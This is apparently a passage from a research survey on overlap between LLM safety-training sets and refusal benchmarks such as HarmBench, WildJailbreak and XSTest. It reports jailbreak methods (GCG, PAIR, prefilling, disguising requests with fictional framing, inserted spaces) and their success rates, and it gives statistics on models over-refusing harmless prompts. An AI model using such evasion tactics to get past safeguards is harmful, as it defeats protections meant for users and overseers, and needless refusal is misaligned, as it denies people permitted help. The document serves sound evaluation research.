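The first loss applies to harmful texts $x_s$ and reaches zero when the new representation is at right angles to the old one. The second loss applies to retained texts $x_r$ and penalizes any change in their representation. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first loss and gradually moves half of it to the second. Training takes 150 steps, which is about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

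The retain set includes XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, so XSTest is no longer an independent test of whether a circuit-breaker model refuses too much. Zou and colleagues measured refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B.

### The HarmBench results and later tests

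Zou and colleagues chose their settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, which HarmBench allows. The table gives some of their final attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The averages cover plain requests and nine attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. An input-vector attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt, which requires full access to the model.

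| Attack | Mistral | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

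R2D2 did better than circuit breakers only against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and a translation attack not shown in the table. Circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate for every attack without training on any of them.

Later tests were less favorable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), published a month later, concluded that the original assessment may have overestimated the defence. It mentions attacks as simple as putting spaces into the harmful part of a request. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench's behaviors. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) gives examples of harmful requests that a circuit-breaker model answered, but these were selected, so they can't show how often this happens.

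Results may also depend on which copy of the model a researcher tests. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the Llama 3 model released by Zou's team scored 7.20 on a test of general ability, compared with 6.44 for the undefended model. A copy retrained with the official recipe scored slightly below the undefended model.

Most of these failures involved new attacks, so they don't show that familiar requests inflated the HarmBench results. Judging whether familiar requests did so requires looking at the training data.

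### What a BLEU filter removes

Zou and colleagues gave an uncensored language model some examples and a wide range of harm categories, and had it write short harmful requests with replies. They then removed every sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard behaviors. BLEU is a measure of shared wording that researchers developed for comparing machine translations with human ones. In its usual form it is

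$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the training request that also occur in the test request, counting a repeated sequence at most as often as it occurs in the test request. The training request has $c$ words and the test request has $r$. The first factor lowers the score when the training request is shorter than the test request.

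In this example, the test request is "Write out the full lyrics of the Beatles song Yesterday". It has ten words, as do all three training requests in the next table, so the first factor is 1. The calculation ignores capitalization and punctuation.

| Training request | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU | At a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Write down the full lyrics of the Beatles song Yesterday | 9/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 0.78 | removed |
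| What are all the words to Yesterday by the Beatles? | 4/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 | kept |
| Write out the full lyrics of the Beatles song Imagine | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 0.88 | removed |

The filter removes the close copy and keeps the paraphrase, although both are requests for the same lyrics. It also removes the request for "Imagine", which HarmBench's rule would allow.

Near-verbatim copies can pass the filter. "Write out the full lyrics of Yesterday" adds one word to "Write out the lyrics of Yesterday", but the two requests share no four-word run, so $p_4$ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Many programs avoid zeros by smoothing, which adds small amounts to the counts. If the program adds one to the numerator and denominator of $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, the score becomes 0.50 and the filter removes the copy. Zou and colleagues give the threshold but not the smoothing method.

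The filter can also miss a test request that appears word for word inside a longer prompt. If a 40-word role-play contains a ten-word test request and shares no other words with it, the score is only 0.22. This probably mattered little for circuit breakers, because the generated requests were short, but it would matter for a training set of disguised requests.

### What the filter leaves open

At best, the BLEU filter shows that the training set contained no near-verbatim copies of the standard behaviors. HarmBench's rule also bans paraphrases, which the filter can't rule out.

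The filter also did not check contextual behaviors, which probably made up a third of the test. R2D2's reported ASRs, 7.8% under GCG and 59.9% under PAIR, match what one gets by combining HarmBench's published R2D2 results for its 160 standard and 80 contextual test behaviors. Accidental copies of contextual behaviors are unlikely, because each comes with its own passage of text.

Paraphrases of test behaviors in the training set can't account for most of the improvement. Suppose the set contained paraphrases of half the test behaviors and the Mistral model resisted every attack on them. Its average ASR on the other half would then be $9.8/0.5$, or 19.6%, still far below the original model's 76.7%.

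Overlap in harm categories between the training and test prompts is a more serious possibility, because it could affect nearly the whole test. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was most robust on the category it was trained on, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The researchers conclude that robustness largely depends on how close the training data are to the test category. The main model was trained on a wide range of categories, so its HarmBench results are little help in predicting how it would handle a kind of harm missing from its training.

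The two datasets may also have a similar style. Zou, Phan and their coauthor Dan Hendrycks had all worked on HarmBench, and the paper does not identify the examples they showed the generating model.

Developers have since reused the circuit breaker set, and they need to check it for prompts from each new test they use. *HARC* trained on the set and verified that it contained no prompts from the four attack test sets in the paper's evaluation.

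### An audit after overlap removal

Few developers check again for overlap between training data and benchmark prompts after removing it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a second check for a guard model, a small separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The guard model does not refuse requests, so only the check is relevant here.

The training set has 464,092 messages in Russian and English. While building it, the team compared candidate messages with four test sets. They first checked for shared runs of four characters, which removed 92% to 96% of the candidates, presumably because unrelated texts share many runs that short. They then switched to runs of three words. In some stages, they dropped any message with more than 50% overlap. In the stage that supplied most of the data, they dropped only exact copies of at least 40 characters and flagged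 near matches for review, because a stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as harmful ones.

After training, the team checked the whole training set for overlap with nearly all their tests. In Aegis-2.0, one of the four test sets they had tried to protect, 21.3% of the prompts still overlapped with training data. 176 of its 1,964 prompts were exact copies with real content, some of which the 40-character minimum may explain.

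Oblakov and colleagues found more overlap in a test of Russian prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a system's instructions. This test was not among the four protected sets, and the team had used its upstream source for training. At least 27.1% of its 4,417 items (about 1,200) overlapped with the training data, compared with 0.07% (about three) in an English version of the same items. The scan compares words within one language, so it couldn't match an English test item with its Russian counterpart in the training data. The team therefore warns that the low figure does not make the English test independent.

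They also removed overlapping items from the tests and scored the model again. On one set of attacks, all the overlap was in a single category that made up 10% of the test. The model detected 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Excluding the category lowered the detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%, although its attacks may have been easier to detect. Removing the exact copies from Aegis-2.0 changed almost nothing.

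A stable score after such a removal is only weak evidence that overlap didn't matter. The remaining items may include translations and paraphrases of training data, so both groups being compared may overlap with it. The Russian injection score also couldn't have risen much, because the model had missed only four of the 4,417 attacks.

### Word runs, embeddings and shared origin

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared filters on exam questions from three subjects. For each subject, they mixed 100 pairs, each containing a question and its rewording, with 100 random pairs. They reported F1 scores, which are 1 if a filter flags exactly the reworded pairs and 0 if it flags none of them.

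Searching for shared ten-word runs scored 0 on both English paraphrases and Chinese translations. The score on paraphrases partly reflects how they were made, because the procedure rejected any that such a search could find. An English embedding model scored at least 0.80 on paraphrases but below 0.20 on translations. A multilingual embedding model scored above 0.93 in five of six cases but only 0.11 in the sixth, English paraphrases of history questions. The most reliable method, which used embeddings to find candidates and a strong language model to judge each pair, scored at least 0.94 in every case.

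Paraphrases missed during removal can have a large effect on benchmark scores. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on a set of exam questions after training on reworded versions of them. The effect on refusal may be different, since exam questions have specific answers to memorize, while one refusal can serve for many harmful requests.

The length of the word run largely determines which copies a search can find. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports the overlap between its training data and two agent-safety tests for runs of 1 to 13 words. The overlap was substantial for short runs, which are mostly common phrases, and zero at 10 and 13 words. The zeros are good evidence against long verbatim copies, but they would be much weaker evidence against copies of short harmful requests, because a nine-word request contains no ten-word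 run and even an exact copy would be missed.

Comparing prompts by embedding similarity requires a threshold, and the same threshold can have very different effects on different datasets. *Intent Laundering* used a threshold of 0.90 to reduce AdvBench to 207 instructions, but the same threshold removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors. Yang and colleagues likewise found no single threshold that suited every exam subject.

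Combining methods can still miss near-duplicates. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes three checks, which look for exact matches, shared eight-word runs and embedding similarities between 0.75 and 0.95. It excludes higher similarities on the grounds that exact matching has already found those pairs. But if one word of a seven-word request is changed, the two versions are not an exact match and share no eight-word run. If their similarity is 0.96, all three checks miss the pair.

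Grouping by shared origin keeps everything from one source on the same side of the split, so it doesn't require judging how similar prompts are. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, holds out whole datasets in turn. It treats two of its 18 datasets as one because they come from password games with identical system prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) applies this to single prompts, keeping each rewrite on the same side as its original. Grouping would have protected both language versions of the prompt-injection test if the team had kept everything from the upstream source out of training. However, grouping depends on good records and misses undocumented copies.

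| Method | What it finds | What it can miss | Data discarded in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character runs, including BLEU | copies and light edits | paraphrases, translations | from 0.2% to 96% |
| Embedding similarity | many paraphrases | translations, unless the model is multilingual; pairs just below the threshold | depends on the threshold |
| Embedding search and a judge model | most paraphrases and translations | pairs that the search doesn't select | depends on the judge's instructions |
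| Grouping by shared origin | related prompts in any wording | copies with no recorded source | every prompt from a held-out source |

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed 27 of 12,999 prompts (0.2%). Apart from exact matches, it removed a prompt only if it shared both runs of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named organization, with a benchmark prompt. This rule kept the loss small, but it would also leave in a paraphrase that shared few words with the benchmark prompt.

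Researchers can instead remove the overlapping prompts from the evaluation, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* did with BeaverTails. This loses no training data, but the resulting score is not comparable with scores on the full test set.

### STAR-1, an open safety-training set with documented filters

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a public set of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning and safe answers, for training models that reason before they reply. They began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, including HarmBench, the Trojan Detection Challenge, ALERT and HEx-PHI.

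Wang and colleagues removed instructions that shared eight consecutive words with a test prompt. They also removed any with an embedding similarity to a test prompt above 0.7, or a similarity above 0.6 on TF-IDF, a measure of shared vocabulary that gives rare words more weight. They used similar filters to remove duplicates within the training data. Together these steps left 40,961 instructions, a reduction of 92%. They don't report how many of the removed instructions were duplicates and how many overlapped with test prompts. They then selected the final 1,000 for quality and variety.

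The embedding threshold of 0.7 is strict. Wang and colleagues used the same small embedding model as the AdvBench audit. In that audit, most instructions matched another in the dataset even at 0.85. A filter at 0.7 should therefore remove many paraphrases that BLEU would keep, along with some requests that differ from any in the test.

After training, the safety scores of five reasoning models on four benchmarks rose by an average of 40 percentage points. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 99% safe responses on JailbreakBench and from 68.4% to 86.8% on harmful requests from WildChat. The higher final score on JailbreakBench does not by itself indicate contamination, because Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher on JailbreakBench (96%) than on the WildChat requests (71.6%).

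Still, 27 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors come from the Trojan Detection Challenge or HarmBench, both of which were training sources. The filters should have removed close copies of these behaviors, but Wang and colleagues could also have left the two sources out. HarmBench's 510 behaviors make up less than 0.1% of the original pool, so omitting them would barely have reduced its size. Similarity filters would still be useful because copies could remain in the larger collections.

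### How to report a threshold

A developer who reports a filter's threshold, such as "BLEU above 0.3" or "similarity above 0.7", should also state which part of each example the filter compared, which test sets it covered, which version of the measure or embedding model it used, and how many examples it removed for each test set. The threshold alone is not enough for someone else to repeat the filter or judge how strict it was.

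NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for removing benchmark questions from training data. It compares user messages with test questions using runs of 8 and 13 words and embeddings of overlapping passages. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5 can go to a judge model, whose instructions the report prints. The judge labels the relationship, from a direct copy or paraphrase to an overlap in style, and rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removes a training example only if the label counts as contamination and the rating is at least 3. The 30 benchmarks on its list include tests of bias and of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, but not AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, so the filter provides no assurance that prompts from those refusal tests were removed.

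Developers should also report how close the remaining examples are to the test, so that readers can see whether a slightly lower threshold would have flagged many more. *StepGuard* reports the maximum, 99th percentile and average similarity between test items and their nearest training examples, along with the typical similarity within the training data for comparison. For user instructions, at least 99.7% of test items had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more.

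The filter itself also needs to be tested. Oblakov and colleagues put known test items back into the data, some of them shortened by 20%, and confirmed that their scan gave these items high overlap scores. They did not include translations in this check, and the scan missed them. A developer who wants to claim that no paraphrases remain should add some known paraphrases to the data and report how many the filter finds.

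## WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix as training sets with their own tests

A test isn't independent of a training set if the same team wrote both with the same tools, even after duplicates are removed from the training set. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two large public collections from mid-2024, each have a training part and a test part. WildJailbreak is for training models to refuse harmful requests, disguised or plain, while still answering harmless ones. WildGuardMix is for training classifiers such as WildGuard, which many evaluations use as a scorer. Developers have since trained models on both collections and reported results on both tests.

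### How the two collections were built

*WildTeaming at Scale* took real conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged from two public logs of people talking to chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It kept about 16,850 user prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. After 35 jailbreak tactics were identified by hand, GPT-4 was used to find more, which produced 5,688 distinct groups of tactics. One tactic is to ask for a content warning before the harmful text, and another is to hide the harm in a joke.

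GPT-4 then wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 categories and as many harmless requests that seem risky. GPT-4 or Mixtral disguised requests by rewriting each one with two to seven tactics from the 500 most common groups of tactics. A request for the lyrics of "Yesterday" might become a film scene in which a retired music teacher recites them. The 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,706 disguised harmless ones bring WildJailbreak's training set to about 262,000 prompts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5.

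WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 210 disguised harmless ones (250 elsewhere in the same paper). Its harmful requests are HarmBench's standard behaviors, so they are out-of-distribution, but their disguises use the same 500 groups of tactics as the training set. *ReSI* labels its WildJailbreak results "in-distribution safety", which describes the disguises better than the requests.

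*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the second collection, WildGuardMix. Six of the paper's eight authors also worked on WildJailbreak. Like WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix covers 13 categories of harm, and it uses the same method to disguise its generated prompts. The training set adds real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and prompts from Anthropic's red-team transcripts and preference data. Of its 86,759 items, 37,976 pair a prompt with a reply and the rest are prompts alone.

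Rao and colleagues built the test part, WildGuardTest, by setting aside 1,725 prompts with replies from the generated data and having three people label each one. Its requests and attacks both come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Unlike the training part, it contains no prompts from real users.

### Scores before and after training on WildJailbreak

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports how much training on WildJailbreak changed a model's results on WildJailbreak's own test and on others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 ordinary examples without refusals, then repeated the training with different parts of WildJailbreak added. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. DoAnythingNow puts HarmBench behaviors into jailbreak templates written by users, so the requests in all three tests come from HarmBench.

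| Safety data added | WildJailbreak test | DoAnythingNow | Plain HarmBench | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Disguised prompts only | 2.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 1.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 54.8 |

Training on all four types helped on every test, so the model learned something that carries over to other disguises. But the remaining ASR was eight times as high on DoAnythingNow as on WildJailbreak's own test, where it was 1.7%. Relying on that test alone would badly underestimate how often a different kind of disguise gets through.

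The model in the last row refused almost every disguised harmful request, yet it complied with about a third of HarmBench's plain requests, which are normally easier to refuse. It also refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse prompts because of their disguised style. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data eliminated most of the needless refusals, but the ASR on plain requests was still 20.8%. A model can therefore score well on the WildJailbreak test and still have a serious weakness against simpler requests from the same source.

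The improvement on WildJailbreak's test probably also looks larger than it was. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on the weakest model of at least one family. One of those families was Tulu 2, and the model in the first row was trained on almost the same data, so its ASR of 71.0% is partly a result of that selection.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which took part in both projects, published the training data of its Tülu 3 models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), supervised fine-tuning used 939,344 prompts, including 50,000 each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Another 10,983 came from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply comply with, such as those that are unsafe or lack necessary information. Preference training used up to 26,356 prompts each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

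The team checked its training prompts against its tests by looking for shared runs of eight tokens. A test prompt counted as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell in runs shared with a single training prompt. A training set counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. The team removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix because of contamination.

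The team had also tried embeddings, but found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that only came from a similar distribution. That difficulty is unavoidable with these collections because their creators made test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. The filter catches long copied passages but not shared tactics.

Tülu 3's safety score is the average of its scores on six tests, two of which are the test sets of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. For mathematics, coding and other skills, the team also set aside tests that it did not look at during development. It set aside none for safety, so all its safety scores come from tests that it used to guide its choices.

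The next table compares Tülu 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model with its own safety data. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Tülu 3 8B, final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| WildJailbreak test | 65.6 | 86.7 | 78.8 |
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.7 |
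| DoAnythingNow | 45.0 | 88.3 | 62.0 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 93.3 |

After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 led Llama by an average of 17 points on the collections' own two tests and 18 on the four outside tests. If familiarity explained most of its advantage, the lead should have been larger on the collections' own tests. The final model led by about 13 points on those two and 9 on the outside tests, but that difference comes from a 26-point drop on DoAnythingNow during later training. Scores on the other three outside tests fell by about as much as on the collections' own. These results give little sign that scores on the collections' own tests were inflated relative to the others.

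This is still a comparison between two safety-trained models. *Tulu 3* also reports that the average safety score dropped from 93.1% to 74.7% when the model was fine-tuned without the safety data, but it gives no breakdown by test. The four outside tests are also not completely separate from the training data. Both collections include harmless training prompts based on XSTest's categories, and DoAnythingNow uses the kind of user-written jailbreak that WildJailbreak's tactics come from.

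WildGuard also scored the responses on all six tests. So for WildGuardTest, the training prompts, the test prompts and the scorer's training data all come from one collection. This is less circular than optimizing a model against its scorer, because GPT-4o wrote new replies to the WildGuardMix prompts. But a scorer from outside the collection would have made the result more convincing.

The paper *Olmo 3* also reports results on WildGuardTest and the WildJailbreak test for Olmo 3, a later open model from the same institute, again with WildGuard as the scorer. A separate study, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), tested the 7B versions of Olmo 3 on two benchmarks from outside both collections, SORRY-Bench and the industry safety benchmark AILuminate. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

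| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Olmo 3's safety gains extend beyond the institute's usual tests. As with Tülu 3, preference training made the models less safe than they were after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not fully reverse this for the Instruct model. The experiment compares finished versions, so it can't show which training data produced the gains.

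### SafeChain

SafeChain, a 2025 safety-training set for models that reason before they answer, takes its prompts from WildJailbreak. Its replies contain long safety reasoning from a stronger model. If a model is trained on SafeChain and tested on WildJailbreak, the jailbreak prompts in both stages are therefore built from the same set of tactics, though this overlap isn't apparent from SafeChain's name.

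*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Some versions were also trained on SafeChain examples of helpful replies, to stop the model from refusing too much. The paper's main measure of harmfulness is the average unsafe rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. This average hides any difference between WildJailbreak, which is familiar from training, and the other two tests. Familiarity might even make the model look less safe, because the SafeChain examples train it to answer.

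Training another of their models only on harmful political prompts, with no SafeChain data, lowered its average unsafe rate from 26.3% to 0.14%. It also raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused from 2% to 74%.

### A subset of 412 less familiar prompts

The most direct attempt to measure the advantage from overlap concerns detectors, which label prompts as harmful or harmless without answering them. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built HERALD, a detector that measures how strongly a language model's internal representation of a prompt points in a "harmful" direction at each layer. A very small classifier then labels the prompt based on the pattern across layers. They trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak and other sets.

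The paper acknowledges that WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix share WildChat as a source, and that familiarity with the style may have inflated the WildJailbreak scores. To limit this, it uses 412 WildJailbreak prompts selected to share less than 7% of their two-word sequences with WildGuardMix's training data and to use attack strategies that do not occur there.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags:

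$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that flags every prompt has perfect recall but poor precision, so it can't get a perfect F1. Mohammad and Bayazıt calculate F1 separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then average the two.

| Detector | Trained on WildGuardMix | Full WildJailbreak test | 412 prompts | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HERALD, on OLMo 2 7B | yes | 98.4 | 95.7 | −2.7 |
| HERALD, on Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 95.8 | 93.1 | −2.7 |
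| Activation differences, on OLMo 2 7B | yes | 91.0 | 87.3 | −3.7 |
| Activation differences, on Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 90.8 | 87.1 | −3.7 |
| Embedding classifier, on OLMo 2 7B | yes | 94.2 | 90.1 | −4.1 |
| Embedding classifier, on Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 79.4 | 75.9 | −3.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | no | 96.9 | 94.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 96.4 | 94.8 | −1.6 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt say scores fell by 2 to 3 points, though the table shows falls of 1.6 to 4.1. They conclude that overlap gives a modest advantage and is not the main reason for HERALD's performance. The last two rows support this conclusion. The paper says those two guard models have no overlap with WildGuardMix, yet their scores fell by an average of 2.2 points, so the 412 prompts are probably harder for any detector. The six detectors trained on WildGuardMix fell by an average of 3.4 points, so familiarity with the dataset could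 explain only about 1.2 points of their fall.

Small changes near the top of the scale can still matter. On OLMo 2, HERALD went from 1.6 to 4.3 points below a perfect score, and its lead over the better guard model shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9. The paper's text gives a lead of 2.5 to 3 points on the 412 prompts, but its table contradicts this.

The subset may also be less unfamiliar than described. One criterion required word overlap below the 10th percentile, which alone should have left at most about 221 of the full test's roughly 2,210 prompts. It is unclear why the subset has 412. WildGuardMix also probably contains fictional framing, one of the strategies described as absent from it. More than 30,000 of its prompts are disguised with tactics from the same conversation logs, and the WildJailbreak paper lists fictional disclaimers and imaginary characters among the common tactics.

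The mix of harmful and harmless prompts may also have changed, but the description of the subset does not give its mix. A detector that catches 98% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones would have an averaged F1 of 94.0 on the full test, where about nine in ten prompts are harmful, but 97.0 on an even mix. A change in the mix can therefore raise or lower the score by as much as the falls in the table.

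The selection controlled only for wording and strategy. Even if it worked perfectly, the selected prompts would still cover the same categories of harm as the training data, and the same models would have written the disguises in both.

In another experiment, which had a different purpose, Mohammad and Bayazıt trained detectors on HarmBench instead of WildGuardMix and tested them on WildGuardMix's test set. Their F1 was 2.0 to 10.6 points lower than that of detectors trained on WildGuardMix, depending on the detector and the underlying model. For HERALD the gap was 2.0 to 6.2 points. But HarmBench is also far smaller, and training HERALD on only 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered its F1 by 4.2 to 9.4 points, so the amount of data could account for the whole gap.

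Results for the WildGuard classifier are easier to interpret. When Rao and colleagues removed the generated disguised prompts from its training data, F1 fell by 8.4 points on the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest but by only 1.5 on average across five public tests. Removing the real users' prompts instead lowered F1 by 0.2 points on WildGuardTest and 2.2 on the public tests. Training data helped most on tests that resembled it, and the effect was larger than the 412-prompt comparison suggests.

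These detection results don't measure how often a model refuses, because a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that detection and refusal are connected but not the same. When they removed the harmful direction from one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61.0%, so most of the refusals did not depend on that signal.

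Preeti and colleagues' XSTest results suggest that refusal may also be much more sensitive to familiar training data than detection is, though the effect on a model like Tülu 3 is probably far smaller. The Tülu 3 team has already trained and tested a version without the safety data, so it could narrow the question with little extra work by publishing that version's six separate scores. These would show whether the data helped more on the two tests that came with it.

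## Refusal rates when the same requests are reworded

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can test how much its refusals depend on familiar wording. They take harmful requests, reword them without changing what the user wants, and compare the refusal rates on the two versions. For example, "Write out the lyrics of Yesterday" might become "Give me every word of the Beatles song Yesterday".

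If a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, it may have learned surface cues, which are features of the wording that often accompany harmful requests but don't make them harmful. It could have learned these cues from the test prompt itself or a near-duplicate, which would be contamination, or from other harmful requests. For example, a model trained to refuse thousands of requests containing the word "lyrics" might refuse a test prompt because of that word, even if the test wasn't in its training data. In both cases, the refusal rate on the original prompts overestimates the rate on other wordings.

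Individual words can affect refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied harmless prompts that eight open models tended to refuse. Replacing one influential word in each prompt with a synonym that had no harmful associations reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. They had searched for the influential words, so a typical word matters less. The experiment can't show where the models learned to react to those words.

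### Other causes of a gap

Rewording a request with slang, misspellings or a vaguer description may make it harder for any model, or even a person, to recognise as harmful. A model can also refuse a translated request less often because it had little safety training in the new language. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open models refused between 83% and 100% of prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali.

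The way researchers chose the original prompts can also produce a gap in refusal rates. StrongREJECT includes only prompts that leading models refused, but nobody applied that filter to later rewordings, so even a model that had never seen StrongREJECT would probably refuse the rewordings somewhat less often than the originals.

Rewording can also affect scoring, since a casual prompt may draw a casual refusal that contains none of the stock phrases a simple scorer looks for. With commercial models, the company may also run a filter that stops some requests before the model finishes a reply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on 1,319 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals came from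 the filter. Getting a reworded request past such a filter provides no evidence about what the model learned.

A second model could help to separate these effects from familiarity. Suppose that model $T$ trained on the original prompts and model $N$ did not, but the two are otherwise alike. Let $R_o$ be the refusal rate on the original prompts and $R_w$ the rate on the reworded ones. The part of the gap that comes from training on the originals is then

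$$\big(R_o^{T} - R_w^{T}\big) - \big(R_o^{N} - R_w^{N}\big)$$

If $T$ refused 98% of the original requests and 80% of the reworded ones, and $N$ refused 90% and 78%, the gap would be 18 points for $T$ and 12 for $N$. Training would then account for only 6 of the 18 points. None of the experiments below includes such a pair of models.

### The harm-monitor study

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether monitors that check a model's internal activations for signs of harmful requests catch more of those requests than the model's own refusals do. For this comparison, the paper also measures how often 15 open models from four developers refuse.

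One set of test prompts came from the same sources as the monitors' training data, with harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and seven other collections. Another set contained 662 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench in five altered styles: questions, slang, technical terms, dialect and misspellings. The table gives the median refusal rates across the 15 models, with ranges where the paper reports them.

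| Test prompts | Median refusal rate | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, from the monitors' training sources | 94% | 62–98% |
| Harmful, surface rewording | 65% | 32–79% |
| Harmful, with a persuasive argument added | 5% | 1–42% |
| Harmless, from the monitors' training sources | 1% | 0–3% |
| Harmless, with alarming words added | 4% | – |

Keeping related prompts on the same side of the split made the test fair to the monitors, but it did not separate the test prompts from the language models' own training data, which the developers had chosen earlier. The "in-distribution" label that Mishra and colleagues give the first row applies only to the monitors. Some of the language models may have been trained on AdvBench prompts and others not.

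The two rows contain different requests, so the drop from 94% to 65% isn't strong evidence that models rely on surface cues. SORRY-Bench covers some subjects, such as legal advice, that most models will discuss. The paper's list of refusal rates omits the original SORRY-Bench requests, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests three of the same 15 models on SORRY-Bench before and after rewording. Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 28.2% of the original requests and an average of 34.2% when they were rewritten in different styles. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 33.6% to 39.0%. Qwen3-8B rose from 58.6% to 61.9%, but with its reasoning mode on, whereas Mishra and colleagues had switched it off. If these three models are typical, the wording explains only about 3 to 6 of the 29 points, and the choice of requests explains most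 of the rest. This is a rough estimate because the two papers used different scorers and slightly different sets of styles.

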